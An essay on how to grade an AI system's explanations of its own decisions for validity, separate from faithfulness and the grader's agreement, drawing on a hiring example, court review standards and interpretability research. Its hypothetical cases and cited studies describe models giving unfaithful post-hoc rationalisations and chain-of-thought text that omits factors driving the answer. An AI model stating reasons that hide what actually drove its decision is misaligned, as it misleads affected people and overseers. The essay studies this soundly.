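# Grading AI self-explanations for validity without endorsing the reasons

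## Self-explanations and the four questions a grader can ask

A self-explanation is text in which an AI system states reasons for its own decision. For example, loan-screening software might reject an application and add that the applicant's income is too low, or a medical chatbot might suggest a diagnosis and list the symptoms that point to it. People who use or audit such systems often want to grade these explanations, either themselves or with a second AI system. The grade can reflect whether the explanation gets its facts right, whether it supports the decision, whether it reports what actually produced the decision, or whether it appeals to considerations the grader shares. A grader who wants to be fair to a rule she dislikes has to keep her own view of the rule out of the grade, and it is not obvious that she can.

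### How a language model writes a decision and then explains it

Most of these systems are language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. They are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths, called weights, when the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes its decision rules by hand.

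A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens, computes how probable each possible next token is, and outputs one of them. Software adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again. The model produces both a rejection and the sentence explaining it this way.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes what happens when a model runs. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers in order. Tokens affect one another only in a step called self-attention, where the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Roughly, the query represents the information the token needs, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens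 and mixes in their values according to how well the keys match. It keeps the old keys and values in memory, in the "KV cache", to avoid computing them again. All these internal numbers are called activations.

Suppose a model answers a prompt *x* with an output *O* and then gives an explanation *E*. It draws *O* from the probabilities p(*O* | *x*), and then draws *E* from p(*E* | *x*, *O*). By the second step, the text contains a decision and a request for reasons, so a likely continuation is the sort of sentence people write after such decisions, however the model reached *O*. Sarkar (2024) writes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that producing *E* is "simply another execution of the language model", and that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. Anthropic (2025) similarly guesses in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*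 that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums separately.

Sarkar goes further and argues that if a model has no access to facts about its own earlier processing, its explanation cannot reflect them. But the model may have that access. The KV cache carries forward the results of earlier processing, which can include conclusions as well as raw input. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes experiments that changed one value in a prompt and refreshed only the stored entries for that value. The decision hardly changed, because the model had already worked out the conclusion while processing the prompt and had stored it at later tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. So the material for an accurate report may well be in memory when the explanation begins.

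Experiments can test whether the explanation draws on that material. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, forced the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked about it. By default, the model wrote that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also planted a pattern for "bread" in the activations that preceded the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on earlier internal states, not just on the words in the transcript. Lindsey stresses that this is unreliable. In another test, where the model had to notice and name a planted concept, the best models succeeded about 20% of the time.

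Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt even that much in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing planted in the activations. Four openly available models frequently reported a planted concept in these trials too, which suggests that the models detect something unusual rather than monitor their own states. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, and their objection applies more to the planted-concept test than to the one with "bread". The evidence still supports the modest claim that an explanation written after a decision is a further computation, which can draw on the one behind the decision but need not.

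### Kinds of self-explanation

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) counts both explanations of an output and the reasoning written leading up to it as self-explanations. The two relate quite differently to the decision.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The model first writes some reasoning *c*, then draws its output from p(*O* | *x*, *c*), so the reasoning is part of the input to the decision and can help cause it, and on hard problems it probably must. Within a single run, information moves in one direction through a fixed number of layers, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only through the written text. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The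 chain of thought can still omit relevant information. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a diagnosis task on which the model needed its reasoning text, yet that text almost never mentioned the patient's sex, which strongly influenced the answer.

An explanation that a model gives after its answer cannot have caused that answer. At best it accurately reports how the model reached the answer, and at worst it is a post-hoc rationalisation, built to support an answer the model reached in some other way. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studied both orders, explanation first and answer first, and a grader needs to know which order produced the explanation.

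A report on an internal state is narrower. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to state the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word, so a grader can check the report against a number. Lindsey requires that the report be accurate, that it change if the state changes, that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output, and that the model register the state internally before putting it into words. He concedes that his experiments do not directly demonstrate the last requirement. Such a report becomes a self-explanation when the model offers the state as a reason for its decision, as in "the dates in this application raised my estimate of risk".

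Self-explanations differ from explanations that come from outside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most to a prediction. Researchers usually produce highlights by applying a separate technique to the model, without the model stating any reasons.

### A rejected job application

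To see the different kinds of grading, suppose a firm has a written hiring policy for its accounts department. One clause requires the firm to reject any applicant with an employment gap of more than twelve months in the past five years, except for parental leave. A language model screening applications under this policy rejects one applicant and writes that her record shows a 14-month employment gap. The person grading this explanation thinks gaps should not count at all. In her view, they have little to do with how well someone keeps accounts, and counting them hurts people who have been ill.

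She can ask four things about the explanation:

- Are the stated facts true? She can look at the applicant's CV, or ring a former employer.
- Does the decision follow under the policy? She needs the text of the policy. Fourteen months is more than twelve, and this gap was not parental leave.
- Did the gap drive the decision? Neither the CV nor the policy will tell her. She has to investigate the model, for instance by running the same application again with the gap filled in.
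- Does she agree with the policy? She does not.

The policy is the set of rules under which the model is supposed to decide, whether or not the grader would have chosen them. An explanation is valid when its stated reasons are true, the policy permits them, and the decision follows from them under the policy. (Logicians use "valid" more narrowly and do not require true premises.) An operative reason is a factor that made a causal difference to the decision, and an explanation is faithful when its stated reasons match the operative ones. Endorsement is the grader's own acceptance of a reason, its weight, or the resulting decision.

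In the original case, the explanation is valid and faithful, and the grader does not endorse it. Small changes to the case produce other combinations of answers.

Suppose the applicant lives in a poor district and the model has learned a tendency to reject people with her postcode. It would still reject her if she had no gap, but it would invite her to interview if she had the gap and a different postcode. The explanation is valid, because she has a 14-month gap and the policy requires a rejection, but it is unfaithful, because her postcode drove the decision. The same tendency could lead the model to reject her neighbours who have no gap, so they might object even if one holds that the gap is reason enough to reject her.

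Suppose instead that the gap alone caused the rejection, but that it was parental leave, clearly marked on the CV. The explanation is now faithful, since the model rejected the candidate for the 14-month gap and gave that as its reason. It is also invalid, because the policy exempts parental leave. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that a model can get the answer wrong and still report faithfully how it got there. The grader will be right to mark this explanation down, but she may do so because she dislikes the gap rule and not because the model misapplied it.

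Next, suppose the applicant left one job in March 2023 and started another in July 2023, but the model mistook the second date for May 2024. It rejected the applicant because of the apparent 14-month gap, which would justify a rejection under the policy if it were real.

Finally, suppose that the firm removed the gap rule from its policy last month, that the postcode caused the model's decision, and that a new grader thinks gaps are a bad sign. The 14-month gap is real and she accepts it as a reason, but it neither supports the rejection under the policy nor caused it.

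| Version of the case | Is the stated gap real? | Does rejection follow under the policy? | Did the gap drive the decision? | Does the grader think gaps should count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Postcode moved the model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gap was parental leave | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model misread a date | No | Yes, if the gap were real | Yes, as misread | No |
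| Firm had dropped the rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Put a different grader in front of any row and only the last column should change.

### What moved the agent and what counts in favour

Philosophers make a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which move the agent to do it. Its example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be what moved her. The postcode version of the hiring case has the same structure.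 People can also be aware of two reasons and act on only one. For example, someone who hoovers early might know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but do it for only one of those reasons.

The encyclopedia entry adds explanatory reasons to cover cases of error. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The misread date is a similar case, since the gap the model cites does not exist and the misreading explains the rejection.

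These terms need care when applied to language models. A normative reason, in the philosophers' sense, really does favour the action, whereas a company policy can only determine what counts as a reason under that policy. The grader in the original case denies that a gap is a good reason to turn anyone away, but she can still see that it counts as one under the policy.

The other caution is that a motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, and it is unclear whether a neural network has any. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every number in the calculation but cannot tell her which considerations the system took into account, and at first it insists that the intermediate numbers do not mean anything by themselves.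 The term "operative reason" avoids the question of whether the system has motivating reasons, because it requires only that the factor made a causal difference.

There may be several such factors. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, note that explanations differ in completeness, or how fully they cover the causes, and that everyday explanations give only some of them. If the gap and the postcode both contributed to the rejection, an explanation that names only the gap is faithful but incomplete.

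### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Research on explaining AI systems has its own version of the contrast, between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source, though it credits earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that developers train on human-written explanations to produce explanations of its own. These will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system decides.

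They think the mix-up can do real damage. A judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because she will rely on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgements of quality out of any test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by reading whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can report only whether it convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

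An explanation can also be plausible without being valid. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Plausibility is also not quite the same as endorsement, although the two are easy to confuse. The grader who thinks employment gaps are irrelevant may well find "14-month employment gap" a weak explanation for rejecting an accountant, while her successor, who distrusts gaps, finds it convincing. If both rate how good the explanation seems, their scores will differ even when the CV, the policy and the model are the same.

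## Validity as a standard separate from agreement

If the two graders stopped rating how good the explanation seems and judged only whether it is valid under the hiring policy, their scores should agree. To do this, they need a definition of "valid" that doesn't depend on their own opinions of employment gaps.

### What a valid explanation has to get right

Validity requires true reasons, permitted reasons, and a decision that follows from them. A decision follows from the reasons if the governing standard (here, the hiring policy) requires or allows it when those reasons hold and no exception applies. The hiring clause on gaps requires a rejection. Another clause might only allow the firm to reject people with less than three years' experience, and then a rejection and an invitation to interview could both have valid explanations. So a grader who marks an explanation valid is not claiming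 that the decision was the only right one, or even a good one.

Logicians call an argument valid when its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false, and sound when the premises are also true. By their test the hiring explanation fails as it stands, because "she has a 14-month gap" does not entail "the firm must reject her". It needs some extra premises:

1. The firm must reject any applicant with an employment gap of more than twelve months in the past five years, unless the gap was parental leave.
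2. This applicant has a 14-month gap in the past five years.
3. The gap was not parental leave.
4. So the firm must reject her.

The argument is now logically valid, but its soundness depends on what "must" means. The grader thinks a firm has no good reason to reject people over gaps, so she could call line 1 false. If "must" means "must, under the policy", line 1 is true, and anyone with a copy of the policy can confirm it. The conclusion then also includes "under the policy". Validity here roughly means that the argument is sound when read this second way.

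The grader still has to do more than a logician, who takes the premises as given. The model never wrote line 3, which fails in the parental-leave version of the case, so the grader has to look for exceptions that the explanation leaves out.

Informal logic studies everyday arguments that support a conclusion without proving it. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair assess such arguments by whether the premises are relevant to the conclusion, sufficient for it, and acceptable. Relevance and sufficiency carry over to validity, except that the policy determines both: gaps are relevant because a clause mentions them, and any gap over twelve months is sufficient. Acceptability is harder to carry over because it concerns what an audience can reasonably accept without further argument, so it depends partly on the audience's outlook. Validity depends instead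 on whether the reason is true and permitted.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, come close to this when they write that a reason for action is good if it meets a standard. In their example, John gives blood so that the transfusion service will test him for a disease he may have caught. His reason is good if the standard is finding out whether he is ill, but bad if the standard includes not endangering other people, since he could have gone to his doctor. But they ultimately want an acceptable ethical justification from an AI system for the benefits and harms of its use. By that standard, the hiring rule itself would need to be defended, and the grader's opinion of it would matter again.

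### Degrees of endorsement

"Do you agree with this reason?" can mean several things. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides the problem of what an AI system ought to do into three steps: identify the relevant reasons, measure their strength, and combine them into a verdict. A grader can disagree with an explanation at any of these steps. She can also take two attitudes weaker than agreement, finding a reason intelligible and admitting that the rules permit it.

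| Degree | What it means for the hiring grader | Does a validity grade need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the reason intelligible | She sees why an employer might worry about gaps | Only as far as she needs it to apply the rule |
| Admitting it as permitted | She confirms that the policy lets gaps count | Yes |
| Accepting that it counts in favour | She thinks a gap is some reason to reject an accountant | No |
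| Accepting its weight | She thinks a gap of over a year should outweigh a good record | No |
| Accepting the verdict | She would reject this applicant herself | No |

The only endorsement that a validity grade always requires is accepting that the policy permits the reason. This is hardly endorsement, because whether the policy permits a reason is a fact about the policy. The grader has to understand the clause, but she doesn't need to see any point in it. For example, she could apply a rule against applicants whose surnames begin with Q. If a rule is loosely worded, she may also need to know its purpose to tell what it covers.

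She does have to answer questions that resemble the last three rows: whether the policy counts a gap against an applicant, how heavily, and what decision it then requires. The answers are in the policy, and her own answers can all be different.

The degrees of agreement also have no single order, so a single score would hide a grader's separate judgements. A grader might accept the rejection because the applicant failed a bookkeeping test, and still think the gap irrelevant. She might believe that needing a wage should count in an applicant's favour, although the policy forbids considering it.

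### Judges who review other people's reasons

Courts have long graded reasons that the judges would not have given themselves. Babic and colleagues take the appeal court as their model. In the American federal courts, a judge who hears an appeal usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. She does not replace the trial judge's view of a witness's honesty with her own. She reviews the reasons in the written opinion, even if she suspects that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor really decided out of sympathy for the police. Babic and colleagues allow for extreme exceptions, such as evidence of a bribe.

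In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge found that a city had passed over a woman for the job of recreation director because of her sex. An appeals court read the evidence differently and reversed the decision. The US Supreme Court restored the judge's finding, holding that an appeals court may not overturn a plausible account of the evidence just because it would have weighed it differently.

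Appeal courts defer much less on questions of law. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2019), a plain-language summary by the court's staff, explains that judges then apply a "correctness" standard, which accepts only one answer. But a judge who insists on the correct reading of a statute may still think the statute is bad. She does not let her own preferences change the rule, even when she defers to no one about how to apply it. The hiring grader must likewise always keep her preferences out of the policy, but she needs to defer to the model's way of applying the policy only where it leaves room for judgement.

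Government agencies routinely exercise that kind of judgement, and American courts may strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A court may not substitute its judgement for the agency's, but the agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be attributed to expertise or a difference of view. The rule against unintended factors corresponds to admissibility. Contradicting the evidence usually means that a stated reason is false, while ignoring an important aspect or giving an implausible explanation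 means that the decision does not follow from the reasons.

*State Farm* concerned a federal rule that made carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency scrapped the rule in 1981 because carmakers planned to fit belts that were easy to detach, and it expected many people to detach them. The U.S. Supreme Court said this was at most a reason to stop accepting detachable belts. The agency still believed that airbags worked, yet it had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. All nine justices agreed that it had failed to explain itself on this point, and they could agree on that without favouring an airbag rule. The Court told the agency to reconsider, or to keep or amend the rule as its own analysis supported. Justice Rehnquist added in a separate opinion that the agency could still scrap the whole rule if it found a rational explanation.

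In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada gave judges fuller instructions for reviewing decisions by officials and tribunals. A judge should start from the written reasons and look for serious flaws, rather than ask what she would have decided or compare the decision with the answer she thinks is correct. The reasoning itself may be faulty, for example because it is circular or poses a false dilemma, or the decision may be indefensible given the law and the evidence. Minor mistakes do not matter. The definition of validity used here is stricter, because a single false reason makes an explanation invalid, though a grader can note that the remaining reasons would have been enough.

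Under *Vavilov*, a good outcome does not make up for bad reasoning. The Court recalled an earlier case about Delta Air Lines, where it set aside a decision because of its reasoning even though the outcome may have been reasonable. Nor may a reviewing judge replace the reasons given with better ones. (The American court likewise refused to consider reasons that lawyers thought of afterwards, a rule that bears on whether a valid reason must also be the real one.) The *Vavilov* rule is useful for graders because agreement can distort a grade as easily as disagreement can, since someone who likes the verdict will be tempted to fill in whatever the explanation lacks.

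### Intelligible, accessible and shareable reasons

Theorists of public reason in political philosophy have a related dispute. They think the state must be able to justify coercive laws to the people who live under them, but they disagree about what kinds of reasons citizens may offer for those laws. Kevin Vallier (2011) distinguishes three requirements. A reason is intelligible if other people can see that it is justified for the person who offers it, by that person's own standards. It is accessible if they can see that it is justified for that person by standards they all have in common. It is shareable if the common standards make it a reason for everybody.

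Suppose a citizen wants shops to close on Sundays because her scripture commands a day of rest. Her neighbours can see that this reason makes sense given her beliefs, so it is intelligible. Most of them will deny that common standards of evidence support relying on her scripture, and if they are right, the reason is not accessible. If she complains that Sunday deliveries wake her up, anyone can confirm that she has a reason to want them stopped, but people who live elsewhere do not share that reason. If she argues that families need a day off together, she is at least trying to offer a reason that everybody can share.

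Those who demand shareable reasons want citizens to argue about the law from common ground. Vallier and Gerald Gaus object that this needlessly shuts out many religious citizens, because people can accept the same law for their own reasons. They think intelligible reasons are enough. Critics usually worry that their view admits too much, since a fanatic's reasons are intelligible by the fanatic's standards.

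The same worry applies to grading. A screening model that consistently rejects people from poor districts has, in a sense, its own standard, and a postcode is a good reason by that standard. An intelligibility test would therefore accept the postcode. A shareability test would be too strict, because the grader would have to agree that gaps count. Validity is closest to accessibility, with the firm's policy in place of the common standards. The grader, the applicant and the firm can all read the policy and check whether the reason fits it. The comparison is imperfect, because citizens in these theories accept their common standards, whereas the grader can read the firm's policy but dislikes it.

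### The objection that validity smuggles in endorsement

A sceptic can grant all of these distinctions and still doubt that anybody manages to keep to them. The argument goes like this:

1. To grade an explanation for validity, the grader must judge whether the stated reason is relevant to the decision and sufficient for it.
2. Relevance and sufficiency are matters of what is important and how important it is, so these are value judgements.
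3. Someone who makes a value judgement endorses it.
4. So every validity grade contains some of the grader's own endorsement.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Steingrüber and Baum support Premise 2, observing that reasonable people differ widely about which reasons are relevant to a decision and how strong they are. The legal cases also support it, because judges who try hard to hold back their own views still disagree about whether someone else's reasons are good enough.

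All nine justices in *State Farm* agreed that the agency had failed by saying nothing about airbags, but they split five to four over how much it had to say about seatbelts. The agency had decided that it could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in seatbelt use from detachable automatic belts. Surveys had found that use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but the agency thought those cars and their buyers were not typical, and the majority did not challenge that judgement. The majority faulted the agency for overlooking inertia. A driver has to buckle a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Rehnquist and three colleagues did not think the agency had been arbitrary about these belts.

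Canadian judges have had similar trouble. Two of the nine judges in *Vavilov* feared that the majority's approach gave courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, finds a tension in the ruling, which doesn't require officials to interpret statutes as judges would but does require them to comply with principles of interpretation that judges developed. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* describes a later case in which a tribunal refused to hear Ms Pepa's immigration appeal because her visa had expired by the date of her removal order. Two courts found the refusal reasonable, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two.

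This shows that a rule against substituting one's own judgement will not by itself make graders agree. It does not prove that the judges voted for the outcomes they preferred, since they may have differed honestly about what the law required.

Premise 3 is the weak point in the argument. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, imagined a meat-eater telling a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater applies the friend's principles without holding them. In the same way, the hiring grader can report that a 14-month gap is relevant and sufficient under the policy. The firm made a value judgement when it wrote the clause, so the grader does not have to make it again.

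Judges usually commit themselves to more than Raz's meat-eater does. In *Vavilov* the Court based its restraint on respect for the legislature's choice to leave certain decisions to administrative bodies. A judge who accepts that choice endorses the authority of the whole arrangement, but she does not have to endorse each reason an official gives under it. This answers the sceptic fairly well, provided that three conditions hold, any of which can fail: there is a standard, the grader can accept its authority, and it is clear enough to apply.

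### Repugnant, vague and missing standards

Suppose a firm's rulebook bars Catholics, and the model explains a rejection by writing that the applicant is Catholic. No decent grader accepts the authority of such a rulebook. Often she will not have to, because many countries forbid religious discrimination in hiring. Where such a law applies, it overrides the firm's rules and makes the applicant's religion an inadmissible reason for rejection.

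The law itself can be bad. Legal philosophers faced this problem after the Second World War, when German courts had to decide what to do about Nazi statutes. Gustav Radbruch argued that a statute can be so unjust that it fails to be law. H. L. A. Hart thought it more candid to admit that an evil statute is law and then refuse to obey it. If a rulebook were that unjust, a grader who sided with Radbruch would withhold the word "valid", while one who sided with Hart would write "valid under the rulebook" and add that nobody should act on it.

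The definition of validity leads to Hart's answer that the grader needs to recognise which standard is in force but need not accept its authority. The reply to the sceptic has to change accordingly. This approach keeps the grader's own views out of the grade, but it makes the grade less useful because "valid" can no longer mean that the decision should stand. Many readers will still take it that way, so she should always name the standard beside the word.

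Vagueness is a more serious problem for the reply. Suppose the policy requires the firm to reject anyone whose work history shows a lack of commitment. It is unclear whether a 14-month gap shows that. English judges have for decades used a test about as vague, which lets them strike down a decision that no reasonable body could have reached. *Wednesbury Unreasonableness* (2023), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, argues that later wordings of the test, such as "beyond rational justification", are not much better.

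The grader can look for help in the sources *Vavilov* recommends, such as published guidance and past decisions. If the firm has hired dozens of people with two-year gaps, she has good grounds to say that this gap does not show a lack of commitment in the firm's sense. If she finds nothing, the sceptic is right that only her own view of gaps could settle the question, and she can write that the policy does not give an answer. If she marks the explanation invalid because gaps seem irrelevant to her, she has applied her own standard instead of the firm's policy.

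Some decisions have no agreed standard. A man asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job far from his ailing mother, and it advises him to stay because she needs his help. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people are unsure which reasons matter in such cases, whether there is a uniquely right answer, and how anyone would find it. So the grader cannot simply appeal to the correct standard.

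Babic and colleagues give an example in which the verdict depends on whether one judges the outcome or the procedure. An algorithm puts 50 white patients at the front of a queue for kidneys and 50 black patients behind them, although the black patients are younger and healthier. The outcome looks indefensible, but if a coin flip had settled each place, somebody could defend the procedure as neutral. Babic and colleagues don't choose between the two standards in general because they suspect that the choice depends on the context, though they think a random queue for organs would ordinarily be wrong. Two graders who chose different standards would give the same explanation opposite marks, even if both applied their standards correctly.

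Validity in the defined sense does not apply when there is no governing standard. The grader can still check the facts, such as whether the mother is ill, and give a conditional grade, for example that the advice follows if caring for a parent matters more than pay. Alternatively, people could agree on a standard first. Steingrüber and Baum examine proposals to let everyone affected by an AI system help choose its rules, which would justify the rules politically where no theoretical proof is available. They find serious difficulties with these proposals. If such a process did produce rules, a grader could apply them without having voted for them.

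### The hiring explanation, line by line

The hiring policy is clear enough to grade the model's explanation for validity in the ordinary way. Suppose the applicant applied in September 2026. Her CV shows that she left one job at the end of January 2024, travelled, and started another at the beginning of April 2025. The model's explanation is "Rejected: the applicant's record shows a 14-month employment gap."

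| Line | What the grader checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Which policy was in force, and whether any law overrides it | The policy with the gap clause; no law overrides it |
| 2. Truth | The dates on the CV | February 2024 to March 2025 is 14 months |
| 3. Admissibility | Whether the policy lets gaps count | It does |
| 4. Threshold | Whether the gap is over twelve months and within the past five years | It is both |
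| 5. Exceptions | Whether the gap was parental leave | It was not |
| 6. Decision | What the clause requires | Rejection |
| Grade | Lines 1 to 6 together | Valid under the policy |
| Separate note | Whether the grader thinks gaps should count | She does not |

For lines 4 and 5 the grader used facts that the model never mentioned. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to read reasons together with the record, and approved of connecting the dots where the lines are easy to draw, though it forbade them to supply reasons on the decision-maker's behalf. A 14-month gap clearly matches one clause of the policy, and the CV answers the remaining questions. If the model had written "unsuitable work history", the grader would have had to guess which clause it meant, and any valid argument she ended up with would have been hers.

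Even this policy is unclear in some cases, because it does not define employment. Suppose the applicant had done a fortnight's temporary work in the middle of the 14 months. If that counts as employment, she has two gaps, neither over twelve months, and the explanation is invalid. The grader, who dislikes the rule, will be inclined to count the fortnight, while her successor, who distrusts gaps, will be inclined to ignore it. Both should check how the firm has treated temporary work before. If it has no settled practice, they should mark line 4 as unsettled and ask the firm what the clause means.

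## Grading explanations for validity, and keeping the grader's views out

The hiring grader could check one explanation by hand, with the policy and the CV in front of her. A firm that screens thousands of applicants will probably leave most of the reading to a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another. A judge model can most easily check whether a decision matches an answer that people gave earlier. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. It found that 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. But a reference answer is just somebody's decision, so if that person distrusts employment gaps, grading against it measures agreement with that person.

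Researchers have instead tried to grade the reasoning by deriving the decision from written rules, scoring the reasoning on an expert's checklist, or cross-examining the argument.

### Deriving the decision from written rules

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tested rule derivation on decisions to remove or approve posts on Reddit, where both work. Moderators there apply written rules that often allow either decision. When the rules allow both and a model approves a post that a moderator removed, a comparison with the moderator's label still counts the approval as an error.

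Their auditor is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It receives the post, the site-wide rules, the community's own rules, the community's past decisions and a proposed decision. It does not moderate the post. It only works out whether the proposed decision follows from the rules, and it writes its answer in a fixed order:

1. the steps that lead from the rules to the decision
2. the rule it relies on
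3. how much weight past decisions carry (high, medium or low)
4. whether the rules would support the opposite decision too
5. a grade for the decision

At level 1, an explicit rule clearly authorises the decision. At level 2, the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. At level 3, no rule supports it, or the reasoning needs ideas that the rules do not contain. The auditor cites a rule before grading so that the grade depends on the citation.

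Over *N* decisions, this produces two scores:

Defensibility Index = (number of decisions at level 1 or 2) / *N*

Ambiguity Index = (number of decisions whose opposite the rules would also support) / *N*

On 26,902 decisions sampled from ordinary Reddit traffic, the moderation model scored 45.7% on F1, a standard measure of agreement with the moderators' labels, and 92.3% on the Defensibility Index. The two scores are not directly comparable, because F1 gives no credit for posts that the model and the moderators both approved, while the Defensibility Index does. The disagreements are more informative. In a second sample with more contested posts, the model and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times, and the auditor found the model's decision defensible in 5,449 of those cases, or 81%. In about 6% of cases, the model and the moderator agreed but the auditor found no support in the rules.

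The Defensibility Index could be high only because the auditor favors the model's decisions regardless of the rules. The best evidence against this is an experiment in which the auditor graded the same 37,286 decisions from AskReddit, a large community, under three versions of its rules. One version had only titles, one added short descriptions, and one had the full text with examples and exceptions. The Ambiguity Index fell from 18.2% with titles to 8.8% with descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, while the Defensibility Index stayed between 97% and 98%. An auditor that ignored the rules would have given the same grades under every version. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy for vague policies, since adding a brief description to each rule removed most of the ambiguity.

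The auditor is less consistent on hard cases. O'Herlihy and Català ran 100 contested cases through it 1,000 times each. They had picked half of the cases because earlier results had flipped. In 44 of the 100, between 10% and 90% of the runs ended in "indefensible", so a single run on such a case is weak evidence. In another test, they planted 77 decisions with faulty grounds, and the auditor missed 23 even with an added check that the cited rule existed. The typical missed decision cited a real rule but stretched its meaning, which is hard to tell apart from a fair reading of an ambiguous rule.

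Rule derivation would suit the hiring policy, although O'Herlihy and Català warn that hiring would need its own rules and past decisions in a usable form. The method would also need to change because the auditor accepts any derivation of the decision, including one that the original model never offered. Suppose the screening model rejects the applicant with the 14-month gap and writes that her surname is hard to pronounce. An auditor that sees only the decision will find the policy's clause on gaps and pass the rejection. To grade the explanation, the auditor must also receive the stated reason and use only that reason, just as reviewing judges may not supply better reasons than the official gave.

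### Scoring the reasoning on an expert's checklist

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked experts what good reasoning should contain for decisions that have no rulebook, such as whether a man should move away from his ailing mother. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write a rubric of at least 20 criteria for each one. A criterion might be whether the response mentions a particular person's interests, explains how two considerations bear on each other, or avoids recommending something illegal. The expert weights each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviews the rubric.

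A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not met. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and one that meets every negative criterion and no positive one should score 0. The paper's formula does not quite produce this range, though it is clearly the intended one. A response can therefore score well whichever option it recommends, as long as the criteria don't favour one.

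Chiu and colleagues checked the judge by having two experts mark the same responses on 100 dilemmas. The experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-oss-120b, the judge they chose, had an F1 of 76% against the experts' marks in its worst category. GPT-5 scored about a point higher but cost 80 times as much.

Across 14 models, the reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful recommendations, but 48% of those about integrating different moral considerations.

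The judge model only has to decide whether a point appears in the text, so its own opinion of the point should matter little, but the experts' opinions matter a great deal because they chose the points and their weights. The benchmark's smaller companion set comes closer to grading validity, because each of its 150 dilemmas comes with a named moral theory and the rubric covers only reasoning within that theory. An expert can write a Kantian rubric without being a Kantian, much as Raz's meat-eater can advise a vegetarian. Models averaged 66% on Kantian ethics and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 57% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to.

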